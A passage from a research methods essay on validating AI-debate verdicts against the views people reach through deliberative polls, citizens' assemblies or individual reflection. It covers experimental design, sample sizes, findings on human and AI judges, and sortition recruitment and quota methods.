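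The one-sided arm measures how much people's views depend on which side they hear. If they average 6.3 after hearing only the case for the payment and 3.4 after hearing only the case against it, that dependence is strong, and a debate should bring them somewhere in between. An average of 6.2 after the debate would suggest that one debater had overwhelmed the other, and the researcher should check the transcripts before attributing the result to the better argument.

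In the one-sided arm, the researcher should randomly assign which side the AI argues. The chatbots in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) always argued against the participant's initial view. That design suits a study of how persuasive a chatbot can be, but it pushes supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so it gives no estimate of how either argument would change the views of a whole sample. The researcher should also tell people in every arm the same things about the AI systems' instructions, because a debate makes the intent to persuade obvious, while a single system's argument may look like neutral advice. For each of the 60 policy issues in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, people changed their minds less when they knew that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them.

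The balanced text is the hardest arm to beat, and few experiments include a good version of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared conversations with a 200-word written message, but the message argued for one side and was much shorter than most conversations. Carro and colleagues mention a closer comparison by Shi and colleagues (2024), who showed people either a debate between several AI-generated characters or a more traditional presentation of search results. The debate did not change beliefs more, though it gave some protection to people strongly prone to bias. One way to make a fair text is to arrange the debate's arguments by topic and leave out the rebuttals addressed to an opponent.

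Separating these effects takes a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two arms at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

*n* = 15.7 *σ*² (1 − *ρ*²) / *δ*²

people in each arm. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *ρ* is the correlation between the first and second ratings. If *σ* is 3 and *ρ* is 0.8, detecting a difference of half a point takes about 200 people per arm. Detecting the difference of 0.1 between the debate and the balanced text takes about 5,000. Most researchers will therefore be able to show that a debate does something, but not that it does slightly more than a leaflet.

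### Using the same people or separate samples

The researcher could ask the same judges to deliberate or recruit other people for the deliberation. Using the same people is the only direct way to test the individual claim, that each judge would keep their verdict on reflection, because it shows whether a particular judge, such as Maria, changed her mind. Separate samples yield only averages and distributions. Using the same people also rules out the possibility that the two groups' verdicts differ because different kinds of people joined them.

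The disadvantage is that the debate becomes part of the deliberation, so the reference standard might depend on the result of the test it is checking. Maria may defend her verdict all weekend because she has already committed to it, or repeat a misleading argument that she read in the debate. Either would make the two answers agree more than they should. A debate could also make people more willing to change their opinions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people who had first talked to a chatbot that opposed them were more likely to change their position in a later discussion with other people.

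Separate samples avoid this. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, the people who talked to chatbots had not taken part in the deliberative polls used for comparison. But the samples have to come from the same population, preferably at the same time. Otherwise, a difference between the debate verdict and the deliberated view may only reflect differences between the two groups.

A combined design seems best where the budget allows it. The researcher recruits one pool of people willing to spend a weekend deliberating, and randomly assigns half of them to judge a debate first. If the half who saw no debate finish the weekend at 5.2 and the other half finish at 5.7, the debate has moved the deliberated view by about 0.5. The researcher can use 5.2 as the standard for the average verdict, and still see how many individual judges changed their minds. Waiting several weeks between the debate and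 the deliberation would probably reduce the debate's influence on the deliberated view, though more people would drop out.

### What experiments with human judges have found

The largest recent set of evidence comes from the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, which had 507 human judges. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a single AI system arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than in the debate group.

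The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the study had no control group that only answered twice. But the one-sided group also answered twice and did not improve, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the debate group's improvement.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on Covid-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The judges, 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Each session took about 11 minutes, and the judges could question the AI systems. Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, a gain of about 7 points in both groups. Across 448 one-sided sessions, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream beliefs did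 particularly badly in the one-sided sessions, switching from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of them, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Encouragingly, debate helped both groups about equally. For the monthly payment, a researcher should likewise report the shift separately for initial supporters and opponents, because opposite shifts can cancel out.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges do better together. After reading a debate, some judges joined a 3-to-10-minute online chat of two to four people with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% before the debate to 63.0% after it, and was 62.2% after the discussion. Such a short chat is little evidence of what a weekend of deliberation would do, but the result suggests that adding a quick discussion to a debate doesn't improve the verdict. Discussion also brings risks, such as group polarization.

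Voting looked more useful. The researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. These majorities were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident judges more weight raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The unweighted 62.5% is close to what simple probability predicts, since three people who are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent errors will have a correct majority about 61% of the time.

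This advantage does not carry over to questions of value. If 65% of judges favour the monthly payment, then about 72% of randomly chosen groups of three will have a majority for it, although nobody has changed their mind. When there is no right answer, voting only exaggerates the more common view. The researcher should therefore compare the deliberated view with individual ratings rather than group votes.

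Both sets of experiments tested factual claims, and they suggest that debate can correct factual mistakes. This supports part of the case for debate, because a judge's view of the payment depends partly on facts, such as how many people would stop working. But the experiments provide no evidence that debate improves value judgments, such as whether a guaranteed income is worth that loss of work. A researcher could investigate further by adding a few factual questions to both surveys. If the judges who moved towards the deliberated view also learned the most, better information would be a more plausible explanation for their shift than a clever style.

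### Can AI judges replace people?

AI judges are cheap enough to use on thousands of debates, and they are sometimes more accurate than people. Rahman and colleagues gave an AI model the backgrounds and Covid-19 beliefs of their human participants, and it judged 78.5% of the claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the humans. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

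For a question of value, the relevant test is whether an AI judge gives the same verdict as people would. Rahman and colleagues gave the same debates to human and AI judges, and their verdicts agreed about 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Giving the model a human background did not meaningfully change the agreement rate.

AI judges also have prior opinions. In the 2025 experiments on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues told the judge to be objective, but it still chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of debates, regardless of which models were debating. They suspect its prior beliefs strongly influenced these decisions. An experiment that used this judge for the monthly payment might mostly measure the model's prior opinion of it.

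AI judges in a group can also be swayed by the majority. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model discuss a debate. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the copies had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time. Discussion improved the accuracy of groups of seven that mixed models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those were again questions with known answers. For now, AI judges are most useful in pilot runs, where they can reveal that a question is one-sided or that the order of the arguments matters before the researcher pays several hundred people to read them.

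## Choosing between deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and individual reflection

The three forms of extended deliberation differ in how easily a researcher can compare their results with a debate verdict. A deliberative poll produces the same kind of before-and-after ratings as a debate experiment. A citizens' assembly produces recommendations passed by vote, but the vote count usually doesn't show how many members changed their minds. Structured individual reflection produces one person's revised view, and the reasons for it if the procedure requires them.

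The choice also depends on what the verdict is supposed to represent. A deliberative poll suits a claim about the public because it uses a random sample. For a claim about the individual judges, those judges have to deliberate themselves, either in a poll or alone. A citizens' assembly is least useful to someone who needs an answer to a fixed question, and it helps most when a government's options are still open.

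The table compares an example of each form. The example of individual reflection is very short and comes from *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018).

| | Deliberative poll: America in One Room | Citizens' assembly: French Citizens' Convention for Climate | Individual reflection: timed judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A long weekend | Seven weekends over nine months | Up to 8 minutes per question |
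| People | 523, plus 844 in a control group | About 150 | More than 800 |
| Output | Each person's ratings before and after | Recommendations passed by vote | Each person's answer at three points in time |
| Questions | 47 proposals | One broad task, which led to 149 measures | 2,379 estimation problems and 1,769 political claims, of which each person saw a few |
| Main cost | Travel and hotel rooms for over 500 people | €6.7 million in total | Volunteers' time |

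### A deliberative poll: America in One Room

America in One Room, the 2019 poll that included the monthly payment, brought registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that it followed the usual format of a deliberative poll, with discussion groups of about 13 people. A control group answered the same survey twice over the same period, without the briefing or the discussions. If news had changed opinion across the country, the control group's answers would have changed too, but they hardly did.

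The analysis concentrates on 26 proposals that split the parties. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party leaned the same way as its own extremes. In the two largest shifts among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying for legal status fell from 79% to 40%, and support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23% to 62%. The largest shift among Democrats was a fall from 62% to 21% in support for giving every newborn a government bond to spend at 18. The monthly payment was not one of the 26, but the bond resembles it. Democrats who turned against expensive economic proposals mentioned the national debt, which is also an obvious objection to spending $3 trillion a year on the payment.

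The average ratings of the two parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues chose these 26 because the parties were far apart on them, which left plenty of room to converge. On the other 21 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer in only five cases. The people who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals, but someone who starts at 10 can't move any higher. Extreme members of the control group had the same restriction, and the extreme participants still moderated significantly more than those members did.

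A poll is more useful as a reference standard when opinions shift a lot. If support for a proposal only rises from 50% to 51% over the weekend, judges who ignored the debate would still come within a point of the deliberated view. On the immigration proposal, Republican judges who ignored the debate would miss the Republican participants' final view by 39 points. Researchers should therefore report how closely baseline views match the deliberated view, and include some questions on which deliberation changed many minds.

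A weekend of deliberation can also leave little time for each proposal. Each of the five policy areas had a small-group discussion and a session with experts, both 90 minutes long. If there was one of each per area, the total was 15 hours, or about 19 minutes per proposal. A participant may have spent little more time on the monthly payment than a judge spends on a ten-minute debate, although she also had the briefing and a weekend with people who disagreed with her. A new poll intended as a reference standard would do better to cover three or four questions in depth.

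Sample size limits the precision of the comparison. With 523 participants, the percentage in favour of a proposal has a margin of error of at least 4 points. With 150, it would be at least 8. If 55% of judges and 59% of deliberators support the payment, a poll of either size can't show whether the two groups differ.

A more recent source of reference views is the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a deliberative poll from October 2025. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as the workplace, health care and housing. A researcher could run debates on the same proposals while most of the arguments are still current. The margins of error are wide,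 at about 7 points for the national sample and 14 for Colorado. Judges may also distrust what an AI system tells them about how strictly the government should regulate AI.

### Do deliberated views last?

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the America in One Room participants again ten months after the event. They combined each person's ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), reversing the scale for proposals that liberals favoured.

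| Policy area | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

After ten months, about 29% of the shift on immigration and 16% of the shift on foreign policy remained. Participants' move toward more conservative views on the economy also mostly wore off. Only the small shift on health care lasted. Once the researchers accounted for changes in the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seemed to disappear.

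*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* argues that this doesn't matter for public consultation. A deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have just engaged with the arguments. Afterwards they forget, go back to their usual friends and news sources, and hear new and perhaps one-sided arguments, in this case during a bitter presidential campaign.

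This is a reasonable defence if people changed back because they forgot what they had learned. Suppose Maria opposes the payment at the end of the weekend because she has learned what it would cost. Ten months later she supports it again and can't remember the cost. Her earlier view was better informed, so it is the better standard. But she might instead remember the cost and say that the others at her table had made it sound more alarming than it was. Then her later view is the better standard, because she has had time to think away from the group. Average scores can't distinguish these cases, but a follow-up survey could, by repeating a few factual questions and asking people who had changed back why they did.

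More of the change lasted in a later poll on how the United States runs its elections. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab surveyed about 500 people again three months after they deliberated online, as part of its *America in One Room* series. Support for restoring the vote to people who have left prison after a felony conviction rose from 50% to 65%, then fell to 58%. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at polling places rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%. Support for auditing a random sample of ballots rose from 57% to 64% and stayed there. At least two fifths of each shift remained. But the follow-up describes proposals on which the change lasted, so it doesn't show how often views revert. The interval was also much shorter than in the 2019 poll, so it's hard to know whether the subject or the timing explains the difference.

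In October 2020, a year after the weekend of the 2019 poll, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. The researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their characteristics and their opinions in 2019, including their opinions of both candidates. The model worked well for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those with middling policy scores. The researchers think the weekend made these people more engaged in politics, and PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) adds that previously uninterested participants were more likely to know which party controlled the House and the Senate. If the researchers are right, a weekend can have lasting effects that policy ratings don't capture. It is still surprising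 that voting intentions differed so much when policy views had largely returned to where they started.

The rating at the end of the weekend is the best main standard for a comparison with AI debate, because debate judges also give their verdicts while the arguments are fresh. Researchers can use the later ratings as a second standard. If the judges' verdicts match the deliberators' ratings from the Sunday but not those from ten months later, the debate may have reproduced only the part of the deliberated view that fades.

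### A citizens' assembly: the French climate convention

France set up its Citizens' Convention for Climate after the yellow-vest protests, which had begun over a planned increase in the carbon tax. Its members met over seven weekends, according to Caroline Vernaillen, writing for Democracy International. Their task was to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels "in a spirit of social justice". They produced 149 measures in a 460-page report.

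The government chose the members' goal in advance, which affects what their votes mean. One measure would have lowered the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres per hour, and the members considered whether it was a good way to meet that goal. In an open debate on the same measure, an AI system could argue that the goal wasn't worth the inconvenience. Unless the experimenter gives the judges the same goal, a difference between the members' vote and the judges' verdict may only show that they answered different questions.

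The convention's proposals were popular, except for a lower speed limit. The polling company Odoxa surveyed over 1,000 people after the convention finished. Equality by Lot (2020), a blog about selection by lottery, reports that 82% supported adding environmental protection to the constitution, 74% supported compulsory insulation and similar improvements to buildings, and 52% supported a new crime of "ecocide", but 74% opposed the lower speed limit. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021), in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, found the same pattern in two surveys of about 1,000 people each, with majority support for every convention measure they asked about except the speed limit.

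This agreement is weak evidence that the convention's votes represent what the public would think after deliberation. Most of the people surveyed had not deliberated, and when Fabre and colleagues asked people to describe the convention, at most 10% showed good knowledge of it. If the public already supported insulating buildings, an assembly that only repeated popular opinion would have passed the same test. Ireland's referendum on abortion was a more demanding test, because people voted after a long public campaign. But the voters knew what the assembly had recommended, so their decision was not an independent check.

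The speed limit is more informative because the members and the public disagreed. It passed with 59.7% of the members' votes, but most of the gap with the public seems to have existed before the members had discussed anything at length. Fabre and colleagues surveyed the members on the first day and again at the fourth session, three months later, and 28 people answered at least some of the same questions both times. Among them, support for the lower limit rose from 52% to 57%. This is some evidence against the explanation that months of study persuaded the members and would have persuaded the rest of the public too. The people who accepted the invitation may have cared more about the climate, or the convention's task may have influenced their answers from the start.

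This conclusion is tentative because the group had only 28 people. Its members did change their minds on other subjects. Support for denser cities rose from 28% to 60%, and the number strongly opposed to the carbon tax rose from three to eight. On average across six policies, 46% of respondents gave a different answer the second time, though only 13% moved between approval and disapproval. No control group took the survey twice, so some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency in survey answers.

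An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by privately surveying every member of an assembly at the start and the end, with the same questions that the debate judges will answer. The assembly would then yield the same data as a deliberative poll, from people who had spent far more time on the subject. It would still be expensive and have a small sample.

Its reliability would also be hard to measure, because few governments will pay to run the same procedure twice and see how far the results agree. The nearest comparison is between countries. Britain held a climate assembly at about the same time as France, and the Carnegie Endowment (2020) counts more than fifty recommendations from it, compared with 149 measures from the French one. The two assemblies had different instructions as well as different members, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a second French convention would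 have decided. But it shows how much work a researcher would have to do to judge whether two assemblies agree. A poll with fixed questions avoids this work, and its 40 or so small groups give some idea of how much the results vary from one group to the next.

### Individual reflection

Evans and colleagues wanted to know whether machine-learning systems could predict people's slow judgments from their quick ones, which are much cheaper to collect. They gave volunteers two kinds of problem. In the first, people judged claims about quantities without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They stated a probability after 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it, and then 180 more. In the second, people judged whether a claim by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the internet. They had 30 seconds, then 90 more,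 then 360 more.

The slow judgments were significantly more accurate on average, but the gain was smaller than the researchers had expected. People whose first answers were close to 50% tended to become more confident in one direction or the other, while those who started out confident seldom changed their answer. Evans and colleagues think the tasks required too little thought and research for the extra time to make much difference. Participants could also move on early, so some of the "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less.

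Even eight minutes is a short time to reflect, so the experiment can't show how much a person's view of the monthly payment would change over a month. It also tested factual questions, though Evans and colleagues point out that people make slow judgments about preferences too. They tried to collect some by asking researchers how useful various papers were for their work, but didn't get enough answers to analyse.

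The attempt to predict slow judgments is relevant because success would make a reference standard much cheaper. A researcher could collect quick views from thousands of people, have a small number of them reflect for a month, and estimate what the others would have concluded. On the estimation problems, the best method had an average squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for predicting that everyone would answer 50%. On the political claims, it barely improved on that baseline, with an error of 0.123 compared with 0.137. The method also did not use the content of the question or the identity of the person, so it couldn't have predicted which of two people with the same quick answer would change their mind. Language models have become far more capable since 2018 and might do better, but a researcher would need real slow judgments to test this.

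A longer version of the experiment could ask people to rate the monthly payment after ten minutes, a day, a week and a month, giving them new arguments or related cases each time. If most people's ratings stopped changing after a week, the researcher would have a reason to stop there. Stable ratings wouldn't prove that people had reached their full-consideration attitude, since a person can settle on a mistaken view. But if the ratings were still changing after a month, no single date could serve as the standard.

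Ethics courses would be a convenient setting for this. Students already spend weeks on a question, and a teacher with several seminar groups could randomly assign half the groups to study the monthly payment and the rest to study something else. The surveys would have to be anonymous, because students may suspect that the teacher prefers one answer. Students are also younger than the general public, and often better off, so their conclusions would be a poor guide to what most citizens would think. This difference matters less for the individual claim if the same students have also judged a debate.

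### Separating information from discussion

Two experiments suggest that discussion, or something that comes with it, adds a great deal to what people learn from reading. Solitary reflection may therefore not be an adequate replacement for a deliberative poll, even though it costs far less.

The first took place in 2002, when 133 people from the area around New Haven, Connecticut, met for a weekend to discuss whether to expand the airport and whether towns should share the property tax revenue from new commercial developments. All the participants received balanced briefing materials on both issues before they came. Half of them discussed the airport first, while the other half began with revenue sharing (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, 2010). A survey after the first session allowed a comparison between people who had discussed an issue and people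 who had only had the chance to read about it.

Participants who had discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it hadn't changed theirs at all. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* suggests that people had already thought about the airport, since the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on it in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. If this is right, a weekend spent deliberating about the monthly payment will change fewer minds in a year when the payment is a major election issue.

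The New Haven experiment doesn't completely separate the effects of discussion from those of information. Each session included questions to experts, who may have provided facts that weren't in the briefing, and some people may not have read the briefing.

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, dealt with the second problem by making sure people received the information. They surveyed 2,000 adults in Tanzania about how the country should use its newly discovered natural gas. One group met to watch a documentary about the gas and other countries' experience. Another group watched the same documentary, then spent two days discussing in small groups and questioning experts. According to the Center for Global Development, 400 people came to the two-day event.

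The two groups scored about the same gains on a knowledge test, but only those who deliberated changed their opinions. They became more supportive of independent oversight of the gas revenue and of limits on government borrowing. They also turned strongly against paying the revenue out to households in cash, on which opinion had been mixed. This shows that a deliberative process can change people's minds about cash payments when a film on the subject doesn't. It isn't evidence that Americans would reject the monthly payment after deliberating, because a poor country with new gas reserves faces a very different choice from the United States.

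These results should make a researcher cautious about treating agreement on facts as agreement on the whole question. Like the people who watched the documentary, a judge who reads a debate alone learns something, but nobody asks her to explain or defend her view. She may learn as much as a deliberator and still give a different verdict. But a debate consists of arguments for a conclusion, and these may be more likely to change her mind than a neutral film.

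How much this counts against individual reflection depends on why discussion changed people's views. Fishkin and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others. If so, discussion brought people closer to what they would endorse on reflection. But people may also have changed their views to agree with others in the group. A researcher could test the first explanation without a group by telling some of the people who reflect alone that they will have to explain their view to someone who disagrees. If their views change as much as the deliberators' did, expecting to give reasons may be enough to produce the change.

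### Simulated deliberation

Language models could deliberate about the monthly payment thousands of times for much less than a weekend in Dallas costs. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, provide some evidence on whether the results would be a usable substitute. They took 1,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong, choosing the ones on which commenters disagreed most. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussed these in pairs and as a group of three, and chose from five verdicts. In one format the models answered at the same time, read each other's answers and then answered again. In the other they took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own.

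How easily GPT was persuaded depended heavily on the format. When GPT and Claude answered at the same time, GPT changed its initial verdict in 3.1% of cases and Claude in 28.2%, which suggests that GPT was very hard to persuade. But when they took turns, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude answered first, and only about 40% of the time if GPT did. GPT rarely changed a verdict it had already given, but it often adopted Claude's when Claude answered first.

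Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured these tendencies with a statistical model. In simplified form, the log-odds that a language model gives a particular verdict are

*b* + *α s* + *γ*₁ *n*₁ + *γ*₂ *n*₂

where *b* reflects the model's general preferences and the details of the story. The term *s* is 1 if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so *α* measures inertia. The number of times the verdict came up in earlier rounds is *n*₁, and the number of times other models have already given it in the current round is *n*₂. The coefficients *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ therefore measure conformity.

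For GPT, *γ*₂ was 2.16, which multiplies the odds of GPT choosing a verdict by about 8.7 for each other model that has already chosen it. If GPT would otherwise have chosen "not at fault" half the time, one other model choosing it first would raise that to about 90%. The figure would be 84% for Gemini and only 51% for Claude. When all three models took turns, they reached a consensus on nearly every story, but the speaking order affected which verdict they agreed on. A researcher who ran only one order might mistake this consensus for strong evidence.

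The instructions also affected how often the models changed their verdicts. By default, the researchers told the models to put the correct verdict first. When they asked the models to balance correctness and consensus, GPT changed its verdict five times as often in discussions with Claude and eighteen times as often with Gemini. Nobody knows which instructions would make the models behave most like a group of citizens, and the experiment didn't compare the models' conclusions with those of people who had deliberated about the same stories.

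Much newer models have replaced these three, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so the exact figures are unlikely to hold for current systems. With any model, researchers would have to show that simulated deliberation predicts how people's views change in real deliberative polls before it could serve as a reference standard, preferably using polls whose results the model could not have seen in training. Debaters and simulated deliberators are also especially likely to share errors if they come from the same family of models. Until simulated deliberation has been validated, it is best kept for pilot runs, like AI judging.

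## Recruiting participants and estimating who is missing

Most people invited to deliberate decline. If those who accept would reach different conclusions from those who decline, the deliberated view is that of the volunteers, not the public. Organisers can correct for differences between the two groups only if they have measured them.

### From invitation to final survey

Organisers first need a sampling frame, the list from which they draw names. In 2024, the activist Marlene Engelhorn set up the Good Council for Redistribution, an Austrian citizens' assembly, to decide who should receive €25 million of her inheritance. Its sampling frame was the national register of residents. *Participation in the Good Council* (Haselmayer, 2025) reports that of the 10,000 randomly chosen residents who received an invitation, 1,424 (14.2%) signed up.

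Typically, only 2% to 5% of the people invited to join a citizens' assembly accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). The Living Library's *Invited but not selected* reports that 377 of the 8,000 residents invited to a Brussels panel on transport accepted (4.7%). For Belgium's G1000 assembly the figure was 3%, and only 70% of the people it then selected turned up. Far more people say in surveys that they would take part. In Ireland, 54.5% of respondents said they would very probably do so, according to The Loop's *Can citizens' assemblies save our ailing democracies?*

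The acceptance rate of a deliberative poll can look higher because it leaves out people who ignored the survey that organisers run before sending invitations. A critic quoted by openDemocracy describes a Europe-wide poll that surveyed 3,500 people and brought 400 of them, or 11%, to Brussels. America in One Room drew its participants from AmeriSpeak, a standing survey panel run by the research organisation NORC. According to NORC (2020), 34% of the people it approached joined the panel. Members can still ignore each new survey. In one of NORC's general surveys, the recruitment rate was 24.9% and 31.0% of the selected members responded, so the overall response rate was 7.7%. People invited to America in One Room could also decline to spend a weekend in Dallas.

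The sampling frame itself can leave people out. America in One Room was open only to registered voters, although the proposed $1,000 monthly payment would go to every adult.

People who have travelled to an event usually stay. Fishkin and colleagues report that all but three of the 526 people who arrived in Dallas completed the deliberation and the final survey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that 463 of the 526, or 88%, also answered a follow-up survey around the 2020 election. Assemblies lose more people before they begin, because months can pass between the lottery and the first meeting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined dropout in 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the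 least education dropped out at higher rates. People with little money have more trouble attending when a child is sick or they have to work an extra shift.

Organisers therefore choose alternates in advance. Some select a duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, then choose the alternates most likely to restore the panel's balance. In their tests, this generally kept the panel closer to its targets than the usual methods. But an alternate who replaces a 22-year-old cleaner may have a different opinion of the monthly payment, even if they match her age and education.

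### How the lottery balances the panel

Volunteers differ from the population, so organisers constrain the random draw with quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members from each group. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) gives the example of an assembly of 100 with exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree.

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten that must have four graduates and six non-graduates. Each graduate has a 5% chance and each non-graduate a 30% chance. A balanced panel requires some inequality of this kind, but Flanigan and colleagues found that a widely used older algorithm created far more than necessary. It added members one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to make the quotas impossible to meet later. Of the ten assemblies they examined,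 the one with the most volunteers had 1,727 people competing for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The older algorithm gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03%.

Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, works out the lottery before drawing anyone. It starts with a few complete panels that meet the quotas and calculates how likely each panel should be, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has as high a chance as possible. It then searches for another panel that would raise this minimum, adds it and recalculates. Once no further panel would help, it does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, LEXIMIN gave everyone a chance of at least 2.6%. *Maximally Random Sortition* proposes a different kind of fairness, in which every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely. Drawing panels at random until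 one meets the quotas would give the same result, but the paper's algorithm is much faster.

These methods are fair to volunteers, but they can't select anyone who didn't volunteer. A person's overall chance of joining the panel is

*p* = *a* × *q* × *s*

where *a* is the chance of receiving an invitation, *q* the chance of accepting it, and *s* the chance of winning the lottery after accepting. Organisers choose *a*, and LEXIMIN calculates *s* exactly, but *q* is unknown. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) uses a model that starts with a base rate and multiplies it by a factor for each trait. If the base rate is 6%, and being under 30 and having no degree each halve it, a young non-graduate has a 1.5% chance of accepting.

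The paper's simulations show that quotas on several traits do not cancel out these differences, partly because organisers usually set a separate quota for each trait. A panel of two young graduates and two older non-graduates meets quotas of half young and half non-graduate, but it has no young non-graduates.

### What the quotas leave out

Even a panel with the right number of young non-graduates can be unrepresentative. Two 25-year-old women who left school at 16 could fill the same place on the panel. Suppose one follows politics closely and is delighted by the invitation, while the other works weekends, hates public meetings and assumes that politicians will ignore the result. The first is much more likely to accept. The second might also judge the monthly payment differently, since she may doubt that the government would keep paying it.

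In *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, Kübler and Rochat (2024) conclude from earlier studies that educated and politically active people are usually overrepresented, even when organisers try to recruit an inclusive group. People's interest in politics, belief that they can influence it, and willingness to hear opposing views all affect whether they take part. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) reports a large Austrian field experiment in which the people who took part after a standard invitation also differed from the population in locus of control, the extent to which people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. Locus of control seems relevant to whether someone thinks unemployed people deserve $1,000 a month, but no census records it.

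The Good Council recorded volunteers' attitudes to its subject before selecting anyone. The table compares some groups' share of the volunteers with their share of the population. A value of 1 means a group volunteered in proportion to its size.

| Group | Share of volunteers ÷ share of population | Volunteers | Places on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 2.27 | 502 | 8 |
| Compulsory schooling only | 0.38 | 126 | 12 |
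| Aged 60 or over | 0.60 | 267 | 16 |
| Lowest income quarter | 0.60 | 212 | 13 |
| Thought Austria's wealth distribution unfair | 1.15 | 1,231 | 38 |
| Thought it fair | 0.55 | 191 | 12 |

About 87% of the volunteers thought the distribution of wealth was unfair, compared with about three quarters of the population. Without a quota for this attitude, a panel balanced on age, sex and education could still have leaned towards redistribution before deliberation began. The French climate convention may have had a similar bias, since most of the members surveyed on the first day already supported the lower speed limit.

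An organiser of a poll on the monthly payment could set a quota for initial opinion in the same way. This would help, but a yes-or-no quota doesn't distinguish mild opponents from furious ones, and the mild ones may be more willing to spend a weekend with supporters. Volunteers can also lie about their opinions, which are harder to check than their ages. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) studies how much people can raise their chances of selection by misreporting their traits.

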